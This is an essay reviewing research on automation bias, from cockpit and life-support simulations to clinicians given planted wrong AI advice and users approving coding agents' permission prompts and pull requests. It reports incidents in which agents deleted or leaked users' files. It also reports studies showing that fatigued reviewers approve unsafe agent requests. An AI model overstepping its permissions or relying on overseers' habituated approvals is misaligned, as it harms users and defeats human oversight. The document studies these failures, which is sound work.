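The professionals who missed serious flaws in the models they had built with an AI agent may not have been showing automation bias, because people also overlook mistakes in work they do alone. To find out how much the automation contributes to missed errors, researchers have to plant errors in its output and compare how people with and without it handle the same cases.

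Few researchers have directly tested the third assumption, that trust and automation bias stay constant as the degree of automation rises. Many more have studied how bias changes with time, reliability and workload. Their results are relevant because a more automated system often differs in these respects too. For example, a new agent may fail less often than the old one and leave its user with more jobs to attend to.

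### How checking can wear away

In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained both complacency and automation bias by where people direct their attention. Their account runs roughly as follows:

1. An operator has several jobs and too little attention for all of them.
2. Checking a reliable system seldom turns up a problem, so the operator's attention shifts to the other jobs. This needn't be a conscious decision.
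3. The system keeps working, so nothing bad happens.
4. The lack of bad consequences rewards the operator for checking less, and the shift continues.
5. When the system finally fails, the operator doesn't look at the evidence, or looks at it without taking it in.
6. If the operator notices the failure, trust falls and checking increases again.

A pharmacist who double-checks 500 doses and finds them all correct, for instance, learns mainly that checking takes time. If the account is right, automation bias should be weak when people have nothing else to do. It should grow during a run of correct results and shrink after a failure.

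Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had already found support for the first of these predictions in 1993, in two experiments with 40 people in total. In the first experiment, people steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while a program monitored the engine gauges, and they had to step in whenever the program missed a malfunction. The program detected either about 88% or about 56% of malfunctions. This rate stayed constant for some people and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

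People whose program had constant reliability noticed about 33% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with about 82% for people whose program varied in reliability. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. In the second experiment, people had only the gauges to watch, and they noticed most of the missed malfunctions whether or not the reliability changed. Complacency therefore seems to require competing tasks, and constant reliability seems to encourage it.

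Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that missed malfunctions don't prove complacency. Someone with three tasks can check a gauge as often as its reliability warrants and still be looking elsewhere when a malfunction occurs. To establish complacency, researchers have to work out how often a careful operator would check the gauge and then record how often people do.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both kinds of automation bias in 1999, in a simulated flight task with 80 students. All the students had gauges that were always accurate, and some also had a monitoring aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it on the same events. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time, although the gauges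 contradicted it. The experiment only compared having an aid with having none, so it can't show whether bias grows as the machine does more.

### Three aids and one wrong diagnosis

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) compared aids with different degrees of automation. They trained 56 engineering students to run a space capsule's simulated life-support system. The students had to diagnose faults and send the right repair order while recording carbon dioxide levels every minute and responding to an icon.

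One group of 14 students had no aid. The other three groups each had an aid that diagnosed the fault. The least automated aid only did this, the next also listed the necessary actions, and the most automated one carried them out once the student confirmed. The researchers warned the students that the aid could be wrong and told them to check every diagnosis. Checking meant clicking on two to four readings and, for the most complex faults, also trying out control actions.

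The aids diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Six of the 14 students with the least automated aid accepted the wrong diagnosis, as did 7 of 14 with the middle one and 5 of 14 with the most automated one. Without an aid, only one student in 14 got this fault wrong. Bias appeared with every aid, but didn't clearly grow with the degree of automation.

This partly supports the third assumption, but the groups were so small that the experiment could have missed a large difference. A rough 95% interval for the most automated aid, compared with the least automated one, runs from 43 percentage points fewer errors to 29 points more. The planted error was in the diagnosis, which all three aids supplied in the same way, and people might react differently to a wrong recommendation or a wrong action. The researchers didn't measure trust, so the experiment tests only half of the assumption.

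Manzey and colleagues also describe earlier experiments with conflicting results. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) gave pilots an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Inaccurate information did more harm when the aid also recommended a response than when it only identified the type of icing. Rovira and colleagues (2007) found a similar pattern in military command decisions, where wrong advice did the most damage when the aid named a single best option. Lorenz and colleagues (2002) found the opposite in a life-support simulation, because people with the most automated aid spent longer checking its diagnoses. But that aid always gave users a fixed time to veto it, so they gained nothing by hurrying.

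In the 2012 experiment, more automation made students check the aid's diagnosis less thoroughly when checking was laborious. Students with the most automated aid took about 21 seconds to send the correct repair order, compared with about 28 seconds in the other two aided groups, although all three groups received the same diagnosis. For simple and moderately complex faults, they looked at as much of the necessary evidence as the other groups. For the most complex faults, they tended to look at the readings but skip the control actions that would have shown whether the diagnosis was right. However, more automation didn't make students more likely to accept the one wrong diagnosis.

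However, 11 of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it, so a designer who counted only clicks would have classed them as careful checkers. Students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, presumably because something looked odd, while those who missed it spent no longer than they had on correct diagnoses.

### What one failure changes

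In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues gave 88 students the most automated aid and varied their experience with it. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start. It then gave all the students either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. The table shows how many students in each group of 22 accepted the final wrong diagnosis.

| Correct diagnoses before the final error | No earlier failure | Earlier failure |
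|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Seeing an early failure seems to have made students less likely to accept the final error. Only 2 of the 44 students who had seen one accepted it, compared with 9 of the 44 who hadn't. These numbers are small, and an exact test gives a p value of 0.049, so the result is only just significant.

The researchers tracked both trust and checking in the two groups with the longer sessions. In the group that had seen an early failure, trust fell sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. These students examined 97.4% of the necessary evidence throughout, compared with 92.0% in the group without an early failure. Their careful checking continued after their trust had recovered, so anyone who tracked only trust ratings would have wrongly concluded that the failure no longer affected them.

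There was less support for the prediction that bias grows during a run of successes. In the group that had seen no failure, trust rose at first, but checking didn't decline significantly. Students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses were no more likely to accept the wrong one than those who had seen 5. In the first experiment, students did look at fewer readings over time, but they mainly dropped useful but nonessential ones, which seems more like learning the job than complacency.

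A two-hour session may be too short for these habits to form, since in real workplaces they develop over months or years. Averages can also hide a minority who check less over time. In a related experiment at the same laboratory, 7 of 16 students tested in the daytime accepted a wrong diagnosis. These seven had checked less and less as the session went on, and for the decisive fault they looked at only 61.5% of the evidence they needed. The other nine had kept checking carefully and looked at all of it. This fits the idea that repeated success leads people to check less, though apparently this happens only in some people.

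Manzey and colleagues also asked the students in the second experiment what they had seen, immediately after they had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis. Of the 11 who accepted it, six hadn't checked everything. Four had opened all the readings but couldn't report them correctly, which the researchers call "looking-but-not-seeing". Three of these four said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. Some students may instead have read the value correctly and misremembered it to fit the diagnosis. Only one of the 11 knew that the evidence contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, so automation bias in this task was seldom a deliberate decision to trust the aid over the instruments.

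### Telling people how reliable a system is

Describing a system's reliability can make people more careful before they experience a failure, even if the system itself stays the same. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, participants classified samples by their proportion of dark and light cells, with help from an AI that was wrong about one type of sample. They made errors on 13% of those samples if told that the AI was 20% wrong, 20% if told that it was 80% correct, and 29% if told nothing. The first two groups received the same information in different words.

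People can't tell which answers to doubt from a model's average reliability alone. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, gave 72 physicians six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other AI models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. Because they saw both the benchmark accuracy and the traffic lights, the trial can't separate the effects of the two.

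### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

Several recent studies have given medical professionals wrong AI advice, and how alarming their error rates look depends heavily on the comparison. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice for three of the cases.

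Physicians given flawed advice ranked the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for those given error-free advice. If these averages cover all six cases and both groups did equally well on the three with unaltered advice, the first group was right only about 62% of the time on the other three. The training evidently did not fully protect them from errors.

Automation bias is the additional harm from being misled by flawed advice. The trial could not isolate that harm because it had no group without AI. Physicians with flawed advice also lost the help that correct advice would have given them, and would have scored lower for that reason alone. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, therefore goes too far in describing this method as precisely quantifying automation bias.

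*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a randomised study in which the AI generated suggestions even when physicians couldn't see them. When the suggestion was wrong and visible, physicians made the same error as the AI in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When it was wrong but hidden, they still did so in 19 of 47 (40%), so many of the mistakes that looked like deference to the AI would probably have happened anyway. The difference was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a substantial effect of seeing the suggestion.

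Other studies with a baseline did find that wrong or biased AI output lowered accuracy. In a survey by Jabbour and colleagues, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, hospital clinicians judged the causes of acute respiratory failure. They were right 73.0% of the time when working alone, according to McKnight's Senior Living. With a systematically biased AI model, their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points. In a radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, people answered once before seeing the AI's output and again afterwards. Wrong output lowered their accuracy by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 points among students, while correct output raised overall accuracy by 13.4 points.

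Professional experience seems to protect people only partly from automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
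|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was correct, so a hospital that tested them only on correct suggestions would have missed the difference between them. When the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly. As in the Pakistan trial, these figures compare wrong suggestions with correct ones rather than with no suggestion, so the mammograms with wrong suggestions might have been harder to rate even without them.

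Professionals may also accept advice they distrust. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and 9 physicians each judged 21 AI recommendations, 11 of them deliberately wrong. Participants rated their trust in the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale than in the correct ones, yet accepted half of the wrong ones (374 of 748). They also rejected 16% of the correct ones.

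Participants learned after every case whether the AI had been right, and it was wrong about half the time. Their trust still fell by only about half a point over the whole series, and they kept accepting many bad recommendations. One possible reason is that the nurses, who made up most of the sample, had little basis for rejecting a diagnosis even when they doubted it. The researchers recruited participants through a paid survey panel and didn't verify their credentials. The trust score measured how likely participants were to act on the advice as well as their attitude, which makes the gap between the ratings and the decisions more surprising.

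### Busy people and tired people

A heavy workload might make people more willing to accept wrong output, but its effect on trust is unclear. In *Impact of Cognitive Load on Human Trust in Hybrid Human-Robot Collaboration*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) had 54 people build a pyramid of blocks with a robot arm at three levels of difficulty. Participants trusted the robot more when the load was high. However, the researchers made the task harder partly by letting participants see the blocks only through cameras, which may have hampered them more than the robot. If so, trusting the robot more was sensible.

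Guo and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with a missile-command game in which high load lowered trust, but also studies in which people under high load relied more on automated help whatever they believed about its advice. Like the nurse who leaves a doubtful infusion pump running, these people may have no time to do anything else, so asking whether they trust the system would not reveal the risk.

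Unlike busy people, tired people relied less on automation in a study by the Berlin laboratory that ran the life-support experiments. The laboratory tested 32 engineering students in the same kind of simulation, once during the day and once between 4 and 8 in the morning, after they had been awake for more than 20 hours. Half had the aid that only diagnosed faults, and half had the most automated one.

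The students spent longer checking each diagnosis at night than in the daytime (22.7 seconds against 19.6) and looked at more of the necessary evidence (97% against 92%). The aid gave its one wrong diagnosis in each student's second session, which took place at night for 16 students and in the daytime for the other 16. One student accepted it at night, compared with seven in the daytime. The degree of automation made no significant difference to how carefully students checked or to how many accepted the wrong diagnosis.

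The students took extra care at night, but they also rated their workload and effort higher and responded more slowly to the icon. They had apparently shifted attention towards the aid and away from a less important task, the opposite of the shift that Parasuraman and Manzey describe. The researchers suggest that the students knew they were impaired and tried to avoid mistakes, or that checking helped them stay awake.

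These results suggest that strain does not always produce automation bias. But the students had time to check, and the researchers suspected that the effect might depend on a fairly low workload. The experiment gives little reason to expect extra care from someone who is both tired and busy, such as a nurse on a fifth consecutive night shift with too many patients.

### When a lower workload is a warning sign

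Load and automation bias can also reinforce each other. When people have too much to do, checking is often the easiest work to cut, because the automation's output usually looks finished even if nobody has checked it. Checking less lowers their workload, and they have no reason to start checking properly again unless an error soon comes to light.

Suppose a hospital pharmacist approves doses that a program suggests, and the program gets 5% of them wrong. Each dose takes 1 minute to process. A full check adds 1.5 minutes and catches 90% of these errors, while a quick check adds half a minute and catches 40%.

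| Situation | Doses per hour | Minutes of work per hour | Errors missed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal hour, full check | 20 | 50 | 0.1 |
| Busy hour, full check | 30 | 75 | 0.15 |
| Busy hour, quick check | 30 | 45 | 0.9 |
| Normal hour again, quick check | 20 | 30 | 0.6 |

The pharmacist can't fit 75 minutes of work into the busy hour, so they switch to quick checks. The work then takes less time than in a normal hour, despite 50% more doses, but the pharmacist misses nine times as many errors. If the habit outlasts the rush, a normal hour's work takes 30 minutes instead of 50. A manager who gave out the NASA-TLX before and after the switch might credit the program with a large reduction in workload, even though the program hasn't changed.

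In the 2012 experiment, the students with the most automated aid reported the largest drop in workload and spent less time checking than those with the least automated aid, so some of that drop may have come from the shorter checks. But their aid also controlled the oxygen and nitrogen supply during repairs, which would lower workload by itself, and they accepted the wrong diagnosis no more often than the others. The sleep-deprived students checked more and reported a higher workload, which is consistent with a link between checking and workload, although tiredness alone could have raised their ratings.

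Researchers could test whether automation removes work or people simply check less. They would require a fixed amount of checking at every level of automation and plant errors to see whether people actually check. If workload still falls and people catch as many errors as before, the automation has removed work. If workload falls only when people can choose how little to check, at least part of the reduction comes from skipped checks. Recording which evidence people open would not be enough, because the students who looked at the evidence without taking it in would pass.

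## Approving and checking the work of an AI agent

A person can check an AI agent's work at two points. While the agent runs, it may ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. When it has finished, someone has to decide whether the result is good enough to use. People tend to put less effort into both checks as they gain experience, possibly because they have learned what needs checking or because they have stopped checking.

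### Why people stop reading the prompts

Most of the evidence comes from programming, where agents run commands on the user's computer. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, most products in use ask for approval by showing the raw command on a single line. A user asked to approve a setup script can't tell from that line which files the script will change.

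*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents that had damaged, deleted or leaked files, or had a flaw that would let them do so. The user's review of the agent's actions was a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt contained too little information for the user to judge the request, and a few reports involved both problems. To let the agent clear out duplicates, one developer turned off a setting that protected files from deletion, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

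People post about disasters rather than uneventful sessions, so these counts don't show how often auto-approval causes harm. An approval prompt might not have prevented the damage in the 80 cases, because the user could have approved the command anyway. Problems with user review were the least common of the three causes that Zhong and colleagues examined. The AI model's mistakes contributed to 168 reported incidents, and weak safeguards in the surrounding software contributed to 218.

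In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners how they handle permission requests. They interviewed 18 people and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

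The interviewees gave several reasons for approving without much thought. One paid close attention at first, but the requests were so alike that "after that, I stopped caring". Another found that careful reading used up the time the agent saved, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". A third often approved requests because they were rushing to deliver. A fourth, with three hours to finish a job, would read nothing and only test whether the result worked.

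Trust was another reason, as about a third of the respondents (31.8%) said they watched an agent less closely once it had proved reliable. Some interviewees relaxed only when the agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage it can do. Many people also adjusted their attention to the risk, and 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges. This is sensible if people really do it, but the respondents were volunteers describing their own habits and may have been reluctant to admit carelessness.

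People may click "allow" because they trust the agent, out of habit, or because they are tired or facing a deadline. Salerno and colleagues warn against software that learns from past approvals which requests to grant automatically, because it could treat approvals given out of fatigue as preferences. Mitchell and colleagues see a similar risk in training later agents, since developers may use feedback from people who no longer check properly.

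### How often an approval stops anything

Users of Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to the company's post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

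A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness. If 5 of every 1,000 commands are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5% of all commands, and someone who clicks through everything approves 100%. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before it starts, which is more informative. People evidently object when they have something they can read and judge, although they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because it contains an error.

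Many users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of the agent's command-line users had written a rule that approves some commands automatically, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. On Feng and colleagues' five-level scale, these users had moved from approver to observer. If a designer adds prompts to keep an agent's autonomy low, users may therefore raise it further than the designer intended.

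Anthropic also reports an experiment in which a research company hired 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in a test environment. Once in each session, a prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

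Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with that automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. A developer whose own database was at risk would probably refuse more often. The decline over the session fits habituation, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

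Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan that found a similar pattern without planting a dangerous command among routine ones. The 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions, and they had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. When they could set standing rules, they mostly chose to have the agent ask them each time. People apparently want to be asked but make less use of the chance to refuse.

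### Sensible delegation or complacency

Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Users also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience. The share of turns (stretches of work from when the agent starts until it stops) that they interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%.

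Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change of strategy. New users approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, experienced users still supervise the agent but now direct their effort to where it is more useful.

Other figures from Anthropic support this. When its own staff used the agent, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Only 0.8% of the actions agents took through Anthropic's API appeared to be irreversible, and checking every step makes little sense if a person can undo nearly all of them.

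The same data are also consistent with users becoming complacent. An agent that runs without approvals probably does more in each turn, which gives the user more chances to interrupt. Suppose a new user's turns contain 5 actions and an experienced user's contain 20. The rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns would then be a fall from 1 in 100 actions to fewer than 1 in 200. The users with 750 sessions also liked the agent enough to keep using it, and they may have trusted it more from the beginning.

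In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, the user had enough to continue alone or had changed the requirements. Most interruptions were therefore not clear cases of a person catching an error.

In its February post, Anthropic took growing auto-approval and more frequent interruptions as signs of active monitoring. In its August post, it took the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people approve actions by reflex. Both could be true, since a person might ignore the prompts and still watch the agent's progress. But neither set of usage data records how many errors each kind of user missed, so the data can't distinguish delegation from complacency.

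### Reviewing code that an agent has finished

The second checkpoint leaves better public records because programmers on shared projects publicly review each other's proposed changes, called pull requests. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews.

| Average result | First tenth of a reviewer's reviews | Last tenth |
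|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned, correctly, that the agents' code was good. They may have approved code because they had too much to review. Or they may have stopped inspecting it closely. The researchers favour the last explanation, mainly because people who approved more also commented less. They argue that reviewers who had only become more trusting would have approved more but inspected the code just as thoroughly.

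More approvals and fewer comments don't necessarily mean that reviewers are checking less carefully. Reviewers mostly comment when they find something to criticise, so better code would produce the same pattern even if they read every line. The median time between a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but that includes all the time the request spent waiting, so it doesn't show how long the reviewer spent checking the code.

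The agents received updates during the period, so Yu and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of the date. Experience predicted approval better than the date did. But the two are hard to separate because reviewers gain experience as time passes, and it is especially hard here because half the reviewers had no more than 17 reviews.

Between January and June 2025, approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% to 29.1%, while approval of the agents' work rose. Reviewers had therefore come to treat agents' code differently, with or without good reason, rather than becoming more lenient about all code. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a later study of code review, also found signs of habituation in reviewers' behaviour, but not the expected decline in the language of their reviews.

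### Silent defects and confident programmers

Yu and colleagues had no record of the errors that reviewers missed. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, planted errors to count how many went unnoticed. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct program, one with a silent defect and one with a visible defect. Participants had to run automatic tests before handing in their work. The program with the silent defect passed these tests, while the one with the visible defect failed them. The researchers had told everyone that the tests covered only basic functions.

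One task was to add up a customer's charges and refunds. The silently defective program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example might not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects (27.8%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the second. The researchers traced how far each person got.

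| Silent-defect tasks in which the participant... | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| did some checking beyond the required tests | 33 | 32 |
| checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 18 | 22 |
| produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| recognised the defect from that evidence | 11 | 19 |
| resolved it, by this or another route | 10 | 18 |

Almost all participants did more than the required tests, but many of their extra checks were too general to expose the defect, such as running the same example again or asking the agent to check its own work. In five cases, participants produced a result that revealed the defect but didn't see what it meant, like the students in the life-support experiments who looked at the right readings without taking them in. Participants did not check more often in the second round, but they recognised more of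 the defects.

The improvement may not carry over to ordinary work. Between the rounds, the researchers showed participants the results of their first three solutions. One participant, who had expected to pass all three but failed one, then suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly. Programmers at work rarely get such quick and complete feedback on what they missed.

Participants' confidence was almost useless as a warning that they had missed a defect. Of the 43 misses, 34 (79%) came with a confidence rating of 4 or 5 out of 5. People who had failed to resolve a defect were nearly as confident as those who had succeeded, and seeing their first results didn't change this much. Ratings of thoroughness were more informative. The 16 participants who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they resolved. However,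 they gave these ratings afterwards, and finding the defect could itself have made them feel thorough.

Beginners resolved 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced ones 57.1%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to how many defects people resolved, so frequent use of agents doesn't seem to teach people to check them.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. The longer time includes repairing the program, which people who noticed nothing didn't have to do, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes of checking would have caught the rest. The individual tasks don't suggest a simple link between time and success either. People resolved 75% of the defects in the refund task, which took the least time on average (6.1 minutes), and only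 8% in a timetable task that took 8.7 minutes.

Heart and breathing measures from a smartwatch did not distinguish between the three kinds of program or between resolved and missed defects, and eye movements did not do so consistently. But people went without typing for 62% of the time when they resolved a silent defect, compared with 43% when they missed it. They may have been reading and thinking, which an employer who counted keystrokes might mistake for idleness.

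### How long a visible failure keeps people alert

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants resolved the silent defect in 12 of 24 cases (50%) when it came straight after the visible one, but in 1 of 11 (9.1%) when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a single success may restore people's trust and reduce their scrutiny. If so, trust recovered much faster than in Manzey and colleagues' experiment, where students who had seen an early failure kept checking carefully through 20 correct diagnoses.

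The 9.1% comes from only six people, and it is lower than fading alertness would explain. When the silent defect came *before* the visible one in a round, participants resolved about 39%. If a failure makes people more alert for a short time, their results should rise above 39% and then return to it, not drop to 9%. The low figure may owe more to chance or to the particular tasks. The 50% is not far above 39%, so the experiment gives only weak evidence that a visible failure helps at all.

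Like the Pakistan trial, the experiment can't isolate automation bias, because nobody reviewed the same programs believing that a colleague had written them. Participants were probably also less careful because the exercises were short and had no real consequences. One said they would have checked more if the work had been important.

### Less burden or less checking

As with the pharmacist's quick checks, supervision may feel easy because it takes less work or because the person is checking less. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* filled in the NASA-TLX after every task, which could have helped show which explanation was right. But the paper doesn't report the scores, so we don't know whether the missed defects coincided with a lower workload.

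Conklin, Gao and North (2026) discuss the same problem in cyber operations in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*. They describe a submarine technician who has to watch for intrusions on a network of nearly a thousand devices while tracking nearby ships. Many alerts come from faults that the crew can't repair at sea, so the technician learns to ignore the display. That lightens the job, but then nobody is watching the network. The paper is a design proposal and has no experiment. Conklin and colleagues say their central hypothesis, that conditions aboard can predict when people review alerts badly, still needs testing.

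The most direct evidence comes from an experiment on approval prompts. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. In one case, the user had told the agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Several steps earlier, the agent had copied the full invoices into a file, and now asked to send that file to the auditor. The request was unsafe only because of that earlier step, since the recipient was allowed and the file name looked harmless.

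Each of four groups of 20 saw a different prompt. The first prompt showed a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth gave the same facts as the third but arranged them around the consequence of approving.

| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision | NASA-TLX, unweighted |
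|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| With exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| With instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Same facts, arranged by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

The short description had the lowest workload score, about 17 points below the full log, but users who saw it approved the most unsafe requests. A designer who compared only workload scores would have chosen it. In this experiment, lower effort mostly meant less checking, though not necessarily because users were lazy. They often had nothing to check because the description left out the facts that made the request unsafe.

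More information also made people slightly more likely to refuse safe requests. Even with every relevant fact on the screen, participants approved between a quarter and a third of the unsafe requests. The difference between the last two prompts was too uncertain to show that the arrangement helped. Participants were probably more alert than they would be at work, where unsafe requests are rare and people make more than 12 decisions.

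People might still prefer the poorer prompt because it takes less time to answer. Someone who answers 200 requests a day at the median speeds would spend about 54 minutes on short descriptions and 2 hours 9 minutes on full logs. They would also have to concentrate throughout, and workers with a lot of AI to oversee reported more mental fatigue in the Boston Consulting Group survey. The extra 75 minutes would achieve very little if most requests concern changes that the user can easily undo, but could prevent a serious mistake if one request would send confidential invoices to the wrong person.

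## Ways of dividing the work that lower the load and keep checking effective

In the experiment on approval prompts, the version that took the least effort also let through the most unsafe requests. Designers can try to avoid this trade-off by removing work that doesn't help catch errors, or by helping people catch more errors with the same effort. Researchers have tested several methods, but few of their experiments measured both workload and the number of errors people caught.

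### Leaving the choice of action to the person

Onnasch and colleagues advised designers to let people choose the action wherever they might have to take over from the automation, since this keeps them up to date with the situation. However, people who choose the action themselves keep much of the mental work and lack advice that might be better than their own judgement. In Tatasciore and Loft's submarine simulation, for instance, recommended decisions improved performance and lowered workload.

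Leaving the decision to a person can be a greater disadvantage when there is little time to act. *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the US nuclear regulator (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), describes a driving-simulator experiment by Itoh and Inagaki on avoiding collisions with passing cars. One system sounded an alert, another made the steering wheel stiffer, and a third overrode the driver and steered to safety. The first two, which left the decision to the driver, did about equally well. The third worked best, although drivers rated it lowest. A driver about to hit another car has no time to use a better understanding of the traffic, so the case for leaving the choice to people is stronger where decisions take minutes.

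This method also doesn't protect people from errors the machine makes at an earlier stage. In Manzey and colleagues' experiment, students accepted a wrong diagnosis about as often from the aid that left the repair to them as from the more automated aids. The method may help more when the recommendation is wrong, but experiments on this conflict.

### Adaptive automation

Adaptive automation does more of a task at some times and less at others. The aim is to relieve people when they are overloaded and to give work back before they lose track of it. Each change needs a trigger, such as a schedule, a drop in the person's performance or a bodily signal. O'Hara and Higgins don't count fixed schedules as truly adaptive, because a schedule can take help away just as the work gets harder.

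*The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance* (Kaber and Endsley, 2004) reports an experiment in which people did a main task while monitoring a gauge. The main task was automated for 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, and people did it by hand for the rest. They monitored the gauge better when the automation was on for longer, apparently because this freed some of their attention. The automation followed a schedule that ignored how busy people were, so the experiment doesn't show whether timing the help to their workload would be better.

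According to O'Hara and Higgins, Sebok and colleagues (2003) tested the timing of help by recording students' EEG during a tracking task. One group received help whenever the EEG showed a rise in workload. A second group received help on the same schedule as the first, regardless of their own EEG, and a third received it at random. The first group tracked best and reported the lowest workload. Since the second group received the same amount of help, the timing probably made the difference.

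Other experiments make it harder to separate the effect of the help's timing from the effect of the help itself. Wilson and Russell (2007) monitored the brain, heart and eye activity of people controlling four simulated drones. When the signals passed a threshold, the system slowed the targets and made status messages easier to reach. Performance improved by 50%, but only relative to no help, so leaving the help on permanently might have worked just as well.

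Parasuraman and colleagues (2009) compared adaptive with permanent help. Students supervised several unmanned vehicles with target-recognition software that either stayed on throughout or came on when the student began to miss changes on a map. The students noticed more changes and reported less workload with the adaptive version.

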